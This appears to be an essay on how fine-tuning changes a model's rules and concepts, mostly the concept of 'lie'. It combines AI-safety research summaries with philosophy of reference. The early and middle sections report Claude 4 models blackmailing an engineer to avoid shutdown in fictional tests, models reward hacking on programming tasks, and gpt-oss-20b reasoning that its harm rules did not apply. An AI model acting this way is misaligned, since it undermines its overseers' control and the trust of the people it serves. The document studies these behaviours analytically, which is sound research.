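When a model starts to use tools, its rules may stay the same while almost everything else about its situation changes. In fictional tests like the email scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace most of this behavior to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think the models fell back on pretraining in situations this training didn't cover, and continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. One sign of this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

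If so, the models may not have lost a commitment, because they may never have had one that covered tools. The remedy also suggests that format mattered. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to existing safety exercises and made the instructions more varied. The tools were not useful for any of the tasks, and the users' requests stayed the same, yet behaviour in the fictional tests improved faster than it did with plain chats.

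But format can't be the whole explanation. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the figure fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of ordinary chats, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked about as well as the best dataset modelled on the tests. So training on chats can improve how a model behaves when it uses tools, at least if the chats teach it the reasons for acting well.

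In other experiments, the transfer failed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* rewarded gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, for following a written constitution in single-question chats, including questions about not gaming a metric. The same training run also rewarded it for passing programming tasks, which it could do by cheating. The chat training didn't reduce its cheating on other programming tasks. This was a harder test than Anthropic's, because the programming tasks rewarded cheating directly.

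### Later training

Some researchers think that later training tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this elasticity. It distinguishes resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, from rebound, the speed with which a fine-tuned model returns to that behaviour when it is trained further in the opposite direction.

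To test for resistance, the researchers saved snapshots of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier snapshots on data from later ones, and later snapshots on data from earlier ones. For every model and dataset they tried, the penalty for wrong predictions was lower when the later snapshot was trained on the earlier one's data. This fits the theory, but the two directions use different texts, and one may be easier to predict than the other.

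*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that, in this theory, pretraining has a stronger pull than alignment because it uses vastly more text, and a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster because it has moved further from its pretrained state. The paper also argues that reversion comes mostly from examples whose answers differ sharply from what the aligned model would have said. In the invented case of the team that fine-tunes on fact-checking records, these would be the records that call an honest mistake a "lie". Leaving them out might protect the developer's concept, while records of real lies would do little harm.

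Experiments with newer models don't fit a simple pull towards pretraining. Much seems to depend on what the later training rewards.

Kutasov and colleagues trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution, then gave all four reinforcement learning aimed at avoiding harm. The advantage from the documents lasted throughout, but the reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described. OpenAI ran an experiment with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs and left out safety training. The documents made no consistent difference in realistic chats, and on most of the chat tests, behaviour improved during the later training whichever documents the models had trained on.

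Jagadeesh and colleagues went further and fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment on other subjects. The table shows how far scores fell for a model from before the reinforcement learning and for one that had been through it:

| Test | Before beneficial-trait training | After beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
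| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the one with the extra training kept much more of its good behaviour elsewhere. We would expect the opposite if better-aligned models always rebounded faster. We can't tell from this comparison whether rewarding good traits made the difference, because the other model had also missed the ordinary reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might entrench a model's behaviour.

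### When training rewards breaking the rule

*It's Just a Small Weapon* tests a harder case, where the later training directly rewards breaking a rule. The researchers taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution with rules such as "avoid harm" and "be honest", along with two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, but only when they were rewritten as mathematics problems.

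The original gpt-oss-20b went from answering 8% of such requests harmfully to 82% in 60 steps of training. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the increase, but the figure still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm became harmful just as slowly, so the rule probably wasn't what slowed the others.

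The models with a constitution still remembered their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was only a small weapon. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the trained models of their constitution didn't bring back the refusals. Including reasons for the rules in the constitution also made little difference. Li and colleagues had found that reasons made models less likely to twist their rules, but they hadn't rewarded the models for twisting them.

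Some commitments outside the rewarded behaviour survived. After training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks such as composing a thank-you note. Their preference for the listed cheeses mostly lasted, but their preference for America often faded, even when nothing in the later training opposed it. Each constitution had only one training run, so small differences between constitutions mean little.

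### Beliefs that don't govern later learning

A model can hold on to a belief against every argument, and the belief can still have no effect on what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) studied this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, which is earning a reward without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned. One remedy is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to hack, but it behaves much better elsewhere than it would have without being told.

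Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect without a prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents in which reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses in their systems. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate. By Slocum and colleagues' measures of belief depth, the model had acquired the belief.

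They then rewarded the model for hacking on 103 programming problems. Every run with the documents ended with a higher misalignment score (0.37 to 0.55) than any run without them (0.25 to 0.36), although the model should have stayed well behaved in other respects if the belief had worked like the prompt. The documents had already made the model somewhat worse on one test before any reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

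In a second experiment, the documents linked reward hacking with particular ethical views that the model didn't already associate with it. Models that then learned to hack also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. A developer might have similar trouble with documents saying that bluffing in negotiations isn't dishonest. The model could repeat and defend this claim but still become less honest in general after training that rewards it for bluffing.

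Removing an implanted belief might cause problems of its own. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a small course project by Le-Cascarino, implanted beliefs with synthetic documents and then tried to reverse them, following 34 questions through both stages. Its title describes the insertion as targeted and the reversal as untargeted. If this asymmetry is common, restoring a damaged concept of lying could have more unintended effects than damaging it, but one small project is only a reason to investigate whether it is.

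### Erased, outcompeted or tied to a format

At least three mechanisms could explain why a model stops acting on a rule. Later training might undo the small changes to the weights that stored the rule. The rule might still be there but compete with other dispositions, with the context deciding which one wins. Or the model might have learned the rule only for one format, such as chat. These explanations predict different things:

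| Explanation | Does the model still know the rule? | When does it break the rule? | What would a few reminders in training do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training erased it | No | Everywhere | Little more than for a model that never knew it |
| Other dispositions compete with it | Yes | When cues or incentives favour a rival | Restore it quickly |
| It is tied to a format | Yes | In other formats, even before later training | Restore it mainly in the format of the reminders |

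The best evidence that a model's choices can change without erasing what it knows comes from the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues. In it, 164 conflicting examples reversed most of a model's choices, but the model could still state and endorse the charter in chat. The paper gives the size of the conflicting data as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, both tiny amounts.

That result alone doesn't rule out a format effect, because the chats and the crew assignments were in different formats. But the assignments all had the same format, and within them the conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price. Without those examples, the model had followed the charter at about the same rate no matter how expensive doing so became. So a preference for cheap crews must have been competing with the charter.

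A simple return to pretraining can't explain these results either. When a model had been trained on documents about profit, the same number of conflicting examples moved it in the opposite direction, towards a charter that its pretraining text couldn't have contained.

The other mechanisms may still operate in other cases. Claude 4's behaviour with tools looks partly like a format effect, since it improved when the safety exercises only mentioned tools. gpt-oss-20b's preference for America looks more like it was erased, because it faded without any reward for the opposite preference. A tester could check this by giving the model a few examples of the old preference and seeing whether it picks the preference up faster than a model that never had it.

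The remedy depends on the cause of the failure. If a model can no longer identify what counts as a lie, the developer has to teach it again. If a disposition to please the user overrides the rule against lying, more documents about lying may not help, and the developer should instead look for the training examples that reward pleasing.

### People shift with context too

People's answers also depend on who they are with, what they have just read and how the question is worded, as in the experiment about Karen and the swimming pool. Geng and colleagues point out that both what people say and what they do can differ from what they believe, for example because they want to make a good impression. A dinner guest who agrees with her host to avoid an argument hasn't lost her convictions, so a model's giving in to a confident user doesn't prove that it has none.

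People and models differ in degree in how often and how quickly they give in. To measure that difference, researchers would have to put people through the same ten rounds on the same sixty questions. The comparison would probably make some of the models' shifts look less alarming.

Other differences seem to be of kind rather than degree. If a person concedes that Dana lied and later denies it, her friends can remind her of what she said and ask her to explain. A model can give two users contradictory answers about whether Dana lied, in conversations that have no access to each other. Neither answer replaced the other, so the model hasn't changed its mind. In Brandom's terms, each user can keep score within a conversation, but there may be no single score for the model. Stored memories narrow this difference, but only for one user at a time.

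Kutasov and colleagues also found that, after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think". A gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. An actor can answer for a character and then for herself, but she normally knows which she is doing. If a model's answers about its own values depend on whether the question uses its name, it is unclear which answers a developer should hold it to.

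People and models also differ in how they can resist being changed. Someone who reads 164 examples of clerks ignoring a charter can decide that the clerks were wrong, whereas fine-tuning on those examples pushes a model towards acting like the clerks, even if the model would have criticised them had it read the examples in a prompt.

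## Telling a changed belief from a changed concept

When fine-tuning changes the inferences a model draws, the model's beliefs about a subject may have changed, or it may have begun to use a word for a different subject. These problems need different repairs. Suppose Dana mistakenly says that a shop is closed, and the model calls her a liar. If the model wrongly believes she knew the shop was open, it needs better evidence about her. If it uses "lie" for every false statement, that evidence won't help, because the model could have only correct beliefs about Dana and still call her a liar.

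### Cakes, gravity and lies

The model that Slocum and colleagues trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F has a new belief. It presumably still calls the same things cakes, and a baker could show it was wrong by baking one at that temperature. But if it also converted 450°F to 177°C, which is actually about 350°F, we would suspect that it had kept the usual recipe and changed what it meant by "°F".

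Inverse-cube gravity is a harder case. In 1894, Asaph Hall tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by supposing that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. His hypothesis was still about gravity, which counts against making the inverse-square law part of the definition of gravity. A model trained on the inverse-cube law could therefore be describing gravity too, rather than some other force. An exponent of 3 is a much bigger change than Hall's, though. If the model also denied that gravity makes things fall or that heavier bodies exert more of it, there would be little reason to call its subject gravity.

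Suppose a developer retrains a model so that it no longer counts bald-faced lies as lies. The model then says that Carson's student, who denied cheating to a dean who knew he had cheated, didn't lie. A tester should ask it why. If the model answers that the student had forgotten about the exam, it has a false belief about the student. But if it agrees that he knew he had cheated, said he hadn't, and didn't expect the dean to believe him, the dispute is only about what counts as a lie, so the retraining has arguably changed the model's concept.

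Even here, the case for a changed concept isn't conclusive. Carson and the defenders of the traditional definition also agree about what the student did, and we normally take them to be arguing about the same thing, lying. If each side had its own concept, both could be right and they would have nothing to argue about.

### Quine's doubt and Putnam's example

Quine would deny that there is a fact about whether someone has changed a belief or a concept. He thought people can keep or give up any statement by adjusting others. If so, we can't tell whether someone has changed a concept just by looking at which statement they gave up. Mueller (2012), in *Putnam versus Quine on Revisability and the Analytic–Synthetic Distinction*, objects that Quine's denial goes beyond what the logic supports. When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine which assumption to drop, but other evidence might.

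Putnam took a middle position. As Shapiro (2018), in *Changing the Subject*, summarises it, Putnam thought Quine was wrong to deny the distinction altogether but right that it plays no significant role in science. "Bachelor" has a single accepted criterion, being an unmarried man. "Kinetic energy" is different because many laws connect it with other quantities, and no single law says what it is. Newton's physics gives a body of mass m and speed v the kinetic energy

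½mv²

Einstein replaced this with

(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. For a car on a motorway, the formulas differ by less than one part in a hundred trillion. At 60% of the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so Einstein's formula gives 0.25mc² and Newton's only 0.18mc².

Physicists gave up ½mv² because at high speeds it conflicted with the other principles in the cluster, which they kept. Kinetic energy is still the energy a body has because it is moving, and it still equals the work needed to get the body up to that speed. If "kinetic energy" had meant ½mv², Einstein would have introduced a new quantity without correcting anything.

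On Mueller's reading, Putnam thought the same statement could be a fixed guide in one inquiry and an assumption to test in another, without changing its meaning. This suits a developer, who can treat "a liar believes that what she says is false" as fixed while she tests a model and reconsider it when she revises the specification.

Sometimes there may be no useful answer to whether a belief or a concept has changed. Shapiro describes the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann's discussion of the word "simultaneous". According to relativity, whether two events are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion. One could say that Einstein coined a new word with an old spelling, or that he discovered something unexpected about simultaneity. Shapiro thinks it unhelpful to ask which, because the phrase "same meaning" is too imprecise to settle the question.

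### Newton's "mass"

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought relativity had changed what "mass" refers to. Rivadulla disagrees in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change*, arguing that special relativity supports treating mass as a characteristic property of an object. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* grants that the reference of such words can change but finds that Kuhn's followers haven't conclusively established his view.

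Hartry Field offered a third view in 1973. Relativity has two quantities that Newton's word might have picked out. A body's proper mass m doesn't depend on its speed, while its relativistic mass γm grows as it speeds up. Its momentum is γmv. Newton's claims therefore come out differently depending on which quantity we take him to have meant:

| Claim | If "mass" means proper mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
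|---|---|---|
| A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | true | false |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | true | true |

Each reading makes one of Newton's central claims true and another false, so neither is clearly better. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that Newton's word partially referred to both. A claim that is true on both readings, such as the one about the Sun, is simply true. The other two claims have no definite truth value.

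"Lie" could be similar. It might partially refer to all assertions that the speaker disbelieves, and partially to only those that also aim to deceive. An ordinary lie counts as a lie on both readings, and an honest mistake counts on neither. But "the student lied to the dean" would be neither true nor false, because the student disbelieved the assertion but didn't aim to deceive. Retraining a model to stop classifying bald-faced lies as lies would then make its concept more precise, and might not count as replacing it.

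Papineau (1996) defends a related view of words whose meaning depends on a theory. He thinks their definitions are imprecise but harmlessly so, and he rejects both Fodor's claim that there are no such words and the search for a sharp line between the assumptions that define them and the rest. The imprecision in Newton's terms was harmless as long as nobody measured anything moving near the speed of light. The imprecision of "lie" matters when a chatbot that has just leaked its instructions must decide whether to deny having any.

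### Can fine-tuning change what "lie" refers to?

Externalists about reference hold that facts outside a speaker's head help to determine what her words refer to. Their view suggests an argument that retraining a model never changes its subject:

1. What a word refers to depends on its causal history and on how a community uses it, not on one speaker's beliefs or inferences.
2. A language model's words share the history and communal use of the words in its training text.
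3. Fine-tuning one model changes that model's inferences, but it doesn't change the history of English or how English speakers use it.
4. So fine-tuning one model can't by itself change what its words refer to.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, support the claim about history with the story of Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. They also use Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth drew the same inferences with "water" but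 referred to different liquids. Reference also depends on how a community uses a word. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms with "elm" because she defers to people who can.

These examples carry over to "lie" only in part. Samples of water share a hidden structure that chemists could discover, but lies don't seem to have one. The reference of "lie" therefore depends mostly on communal use, and the community disagrees about bald-faced lies. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, also notes the complaint that causal theories make reference too easy, because they can't explain how a scientific term could fail to refer. Hao combines causes with descriptions, and if descriptions help determine reference, a speaker's inferences may matter after all.

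Whether a model's words share the history of its training text is more controversial. Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke with ants whose tracks happen to spell out a sentence about Peano. The ants say nothing, because no history connects their tracks with Peano. A model seems more like Luke, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it belongs to our speech community. Membership may require an implicit intention to use words as others do, like the one we ascribe to children. Gary Ostertag denies that models have this intention, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would agree with him. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald also deny that models belong to the community, but they think models' words refer anyway, because models respond to whether their training text is intelligible.

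Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) that a model doesn't need an intention to keep to a name's established use. People need one because they can choose to use the name differently, but a model can't. Its designers built it to apply words just as they are applied in its training text, so its design keeps it to the established use.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), calls this claim about design contentious, because models process words as lists of numbers and can't look at a beach ball and call it red. He offers a simpler argument that models produce real words, based on their sensitivity to grammar. He compares them to a person who repeats a Swahili sentence with some sense of its grammar and so produces real Swahili words, even if she doesn't know what they mean.

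In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he never claimed models work like people, only that their makers designed them to continue people's use of words. He also argues that grammar isn't enough. If a fluent speaker coughs and the noise happens to sound like "go", she hasn't said "go", because she didn't intend to produce a word. This is a good objection to Green's proposal as Koch describes it, though a model's output is much less accidental than a cough.

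Koch's defence creates a problem for the claim that fine-tuning leaves reference alone. Kripke required an intention to preserve reference because people sometimes reuse a name for something else, as when someone calls his pet aardvark "Napoleon". If a model's design replaces that intention, the purpose of the fine-tuning should matter. A team that trains a model on sloppy fact-checking records still wants it to use "lie" as English speakers do, so the model is wrong when it calls mistaken forecasts lies. But a developer who writes "in this company, 'lie' does not cover bald-faced denials" and trains the model to comply has designed it to depart from common use. On Koch's reasoning, the model's "lie" may then refer to something narrower.

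The argument also doesn't settle whether the model's concept has changed. On Twin Earth, people draw the same inferences but refer to a different liquid. Conversely, two speakers could refer to the same thing while drawing different inferences. A model might use "lie" to refer to lies and still sort cases in a new way, and a developer cares about how it sorts them. Externalism does give her a reason to count the bad classifications as errors. On that view, when the model labels a mistaken forecast a lie, the label is a false statement in English rather than a true one in a private language.

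### Control over old words and new ones

In *Fixing Language* (2018), the philosopher Herman Cappelen argues that if meaning depends on history, experts and patterns of use across a whole community, as externalists hold, then nobody controls how it changes, and usually nobody knows which factors are changing it. Cappelen still thinks people should try to improve their concepts, but they shouldn't expect to succeed by deciding to.

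Meanings can change without anyone's control. Green gives the example of "beg the question", which once meant only to assume what one is trying to prove. So many people misused it to mean "raise the question" that it now means this as well. A few speakers couldn't have caused this. But a widely used chatbot talks to far more people than any person does. If it consistently avoided calling bald-faced denials lies, its users might gradually follow, and it would no longer be safe to assume that fine-tuning one model leaves communal use unchanged.

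A new word has no history or communal use to fix its meaning, so developers should be able to control that meaning more easily. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) recommend coining words for concepts that people and models don't share, partly because a familiar label such as "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume that a model's concept matches theirs.

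Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google:

1. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers, called an embedding. The embedding started as a copy of the one for an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
2. They took 700 questions and added a request such as "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. A stronger model wrote three answers to each question that showed the chosen trait, for example flattery.
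3. Training made these answers more probable and the model's usual answers less probable. It adjusted only the new embedding and left every other weight as it was.
4. They tested the word on 100 new questions.

They then asked the model what its new word meant. In one check, it gave synonyms. In another, it answered a questionnaire about the word, and a Gemini model turned the answers into a written description. To find out whether these explanations were any good, Hewitt and colleagues put each one into the prompt in place of the new word. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is that of the training examples:

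| Trait | New word | Written description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words mostly worked, and the descriptions often did too, although the model had never trained on any description of them. But this check measures only whether a description produces the right behaviour, so a description can pass and still express a different concept. For example, the description of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to cut off sentences or reply with a random word. This description scored higher than the training examples, even though that isn't what "incorrect" means.

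Gemma produced a stranger synonym, "lack", when the researchers asked it about an early version of the word for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models come from Google, so shared training may explain why the effect carried over. An externalist would say that "lack" still has its English meaning, even though neither model responds to it as an English speaker would.

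New words can also be combined. With three words trained together, the model scored 0.48 at producing answers that were short, numerical and more probable according to Gemini, compared with 0.39 when it saw five examples in the prompt instead. But none of these tests examined what else the model infers from calling something a flattering answer, so they provide little evidence about inferential role.

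Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, report that new words outperformed a common form of fine-tuning with the same data and settings, though settings that suit one method may not suit the other. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) warns that learned tokens depend heavily on how they are initialized, and that the task has to be fairly close to what was in the pretraining data. So a new word may mostly give a model a way to refer to something it can already represent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) goes further by letting the model learn to produce the new word as well as read it. It first trains the word to stand for an unwanted trait, then uses the word as the entire system prompt during fine-tuning, and removes it before release.

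An externalist can accept all this, because the training examples work like a naming ceremony. They fix what a new word refers to, which is easier than changing what an old word refers to. This doesn't refute Cappelen either, whose claim is about words already in public use. A developer could coin a word for lies that aim to deceive, but users would still use the word "lie" in their questions.

### Cases nobody foresaw

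Coining a word doesn't settle whether it applies in every future case. Waismann asked in 1945 what we would say if a creature that looked and behaved like a cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back from the dead. Our use of "cat" doesn't determine whether it would still be a cat. He called this the open texture of a concept. It differs from vagueness, because even if a word has no borderline cases now, its use may not determine whether it applies to something we encounter later.

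"Lie" has an open texture too. Suppose Dana lets a chatbot answer her messages. Omar asks whether the shop is open, and the chatbot replies in Dana's name that it's shut, although the opening hours in its prompt show that it's open. Dana never reads the message, and she hasn't said anything she believes is false. The chatbot spoke only in her name, and it may not be clear that it believes anything about the shop. People who learned the word "lie" from other people had no reason to decide whether anyone lies in a case like this.

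Peter de Blanc described a more drastic version in 2011, which he called an ontological crisis. An artificial agent may have a goal that refers to things in its model of the world, and then replace that model with a better one in which those things don't appear. Suppose an agent's goal assigns −1 to any situation in which it says something it believes false. In its old model, a speaker either believes a claim or doesn't. In its new model, a speaker can repeat a claim in conversation, rely on it in calculations and reject it under scrutiny, and nothing corresponds exactly to belief. Until someone connects the goal to the new model, the goal doesn't assign a value to any situation.

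One approach de Blanc considered is to translate between the models so that actions have nearly the same effects in both. If φ(t | s) is the probability that the translation assigns to the old state t for a new state s, and U₀ is the old goal, the new goal is

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U₀(t)

If a new state translates as "the speaker believed it was false" with probability 0.7 and as "the speaker didn't believe it was false" with probability 0.3, the new goal gives that state a value of −0.7. The agent can act on this value, but the value depends on how similarly the two models behave, not on why anyone wanted the agent not to lie.

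Stuart Armstrong's proposal, concept extrapolation, deals more directly with the choice. It applies when features that always occurred together in training later occur separately. In one example from his group, a classifier is trained on pictures in which every happy face has the word "happy" on it and every sad face has "sad". It might learn to recognise expressions or to read the words. Armstrong wants the system to generate both interpretations, detect pictures on which they disagree, such as a smiling face with "sad" on it, and then refer the question to a person or act cautiously. For "lie", the two features would be asserting what one disbelieves and trying to deceive, which nearly always occur together, but the student's denial has only one of them. The method can find such a case, but somebody still has to judge it. It also can't take account of a rival interpretation like quus until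 the system generates it.

### Keeping the inferences or keeping the point

When a new case comes up, a developer can ask the model either to keep drawing the concept's old inferences or to serve the purpose people use the concept for. The old inferences are easier to test because she can list them, and they leave the model less room for excuses. The gpt-oss-20b models that called a home-made knife "only a small weapon" were in effect arguing that their rule served no purpose in that case.

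A concept that kept all its old inferences whatever happened would sometimes become useless. If physicists had insisted on ½mv², "kinetic energy" would no longer have served its purpose. That purpose explains why they gave up the formula and kept the connection with work. But they revised the formula because the evidence had shown that they couldn't keep all the old inferences together, not just because a different formula would have been convenient.

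This seems a reasonable policy for "lie" as well. The model should keep the old inferences until they conflict with each other or stop giving an answer. Only then should the decision be based on the concept's point, and the developer should make and record that decision, because a model deciding mid-task may have something to gain. The policy won't always give a unique answer, since a concept can have several points. For instance, preventing false beliefs and letting people rely on what others say favoured different answers when a user asked the chatbot about its instructions.

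Both purposes support the same rule for Dana's messages, since Omar ends up with a false belief and can no longer rely on what arrives in Dana's name. A developer could therefore forbid the chatbot to send such messages without calling them lies. Calling them lies would force her to give up the inference from "someone lied" to "that person believed it was false". She could instead keep the current meaning of "lie" and coin another word for a false message that nobody believes or disbelieves.
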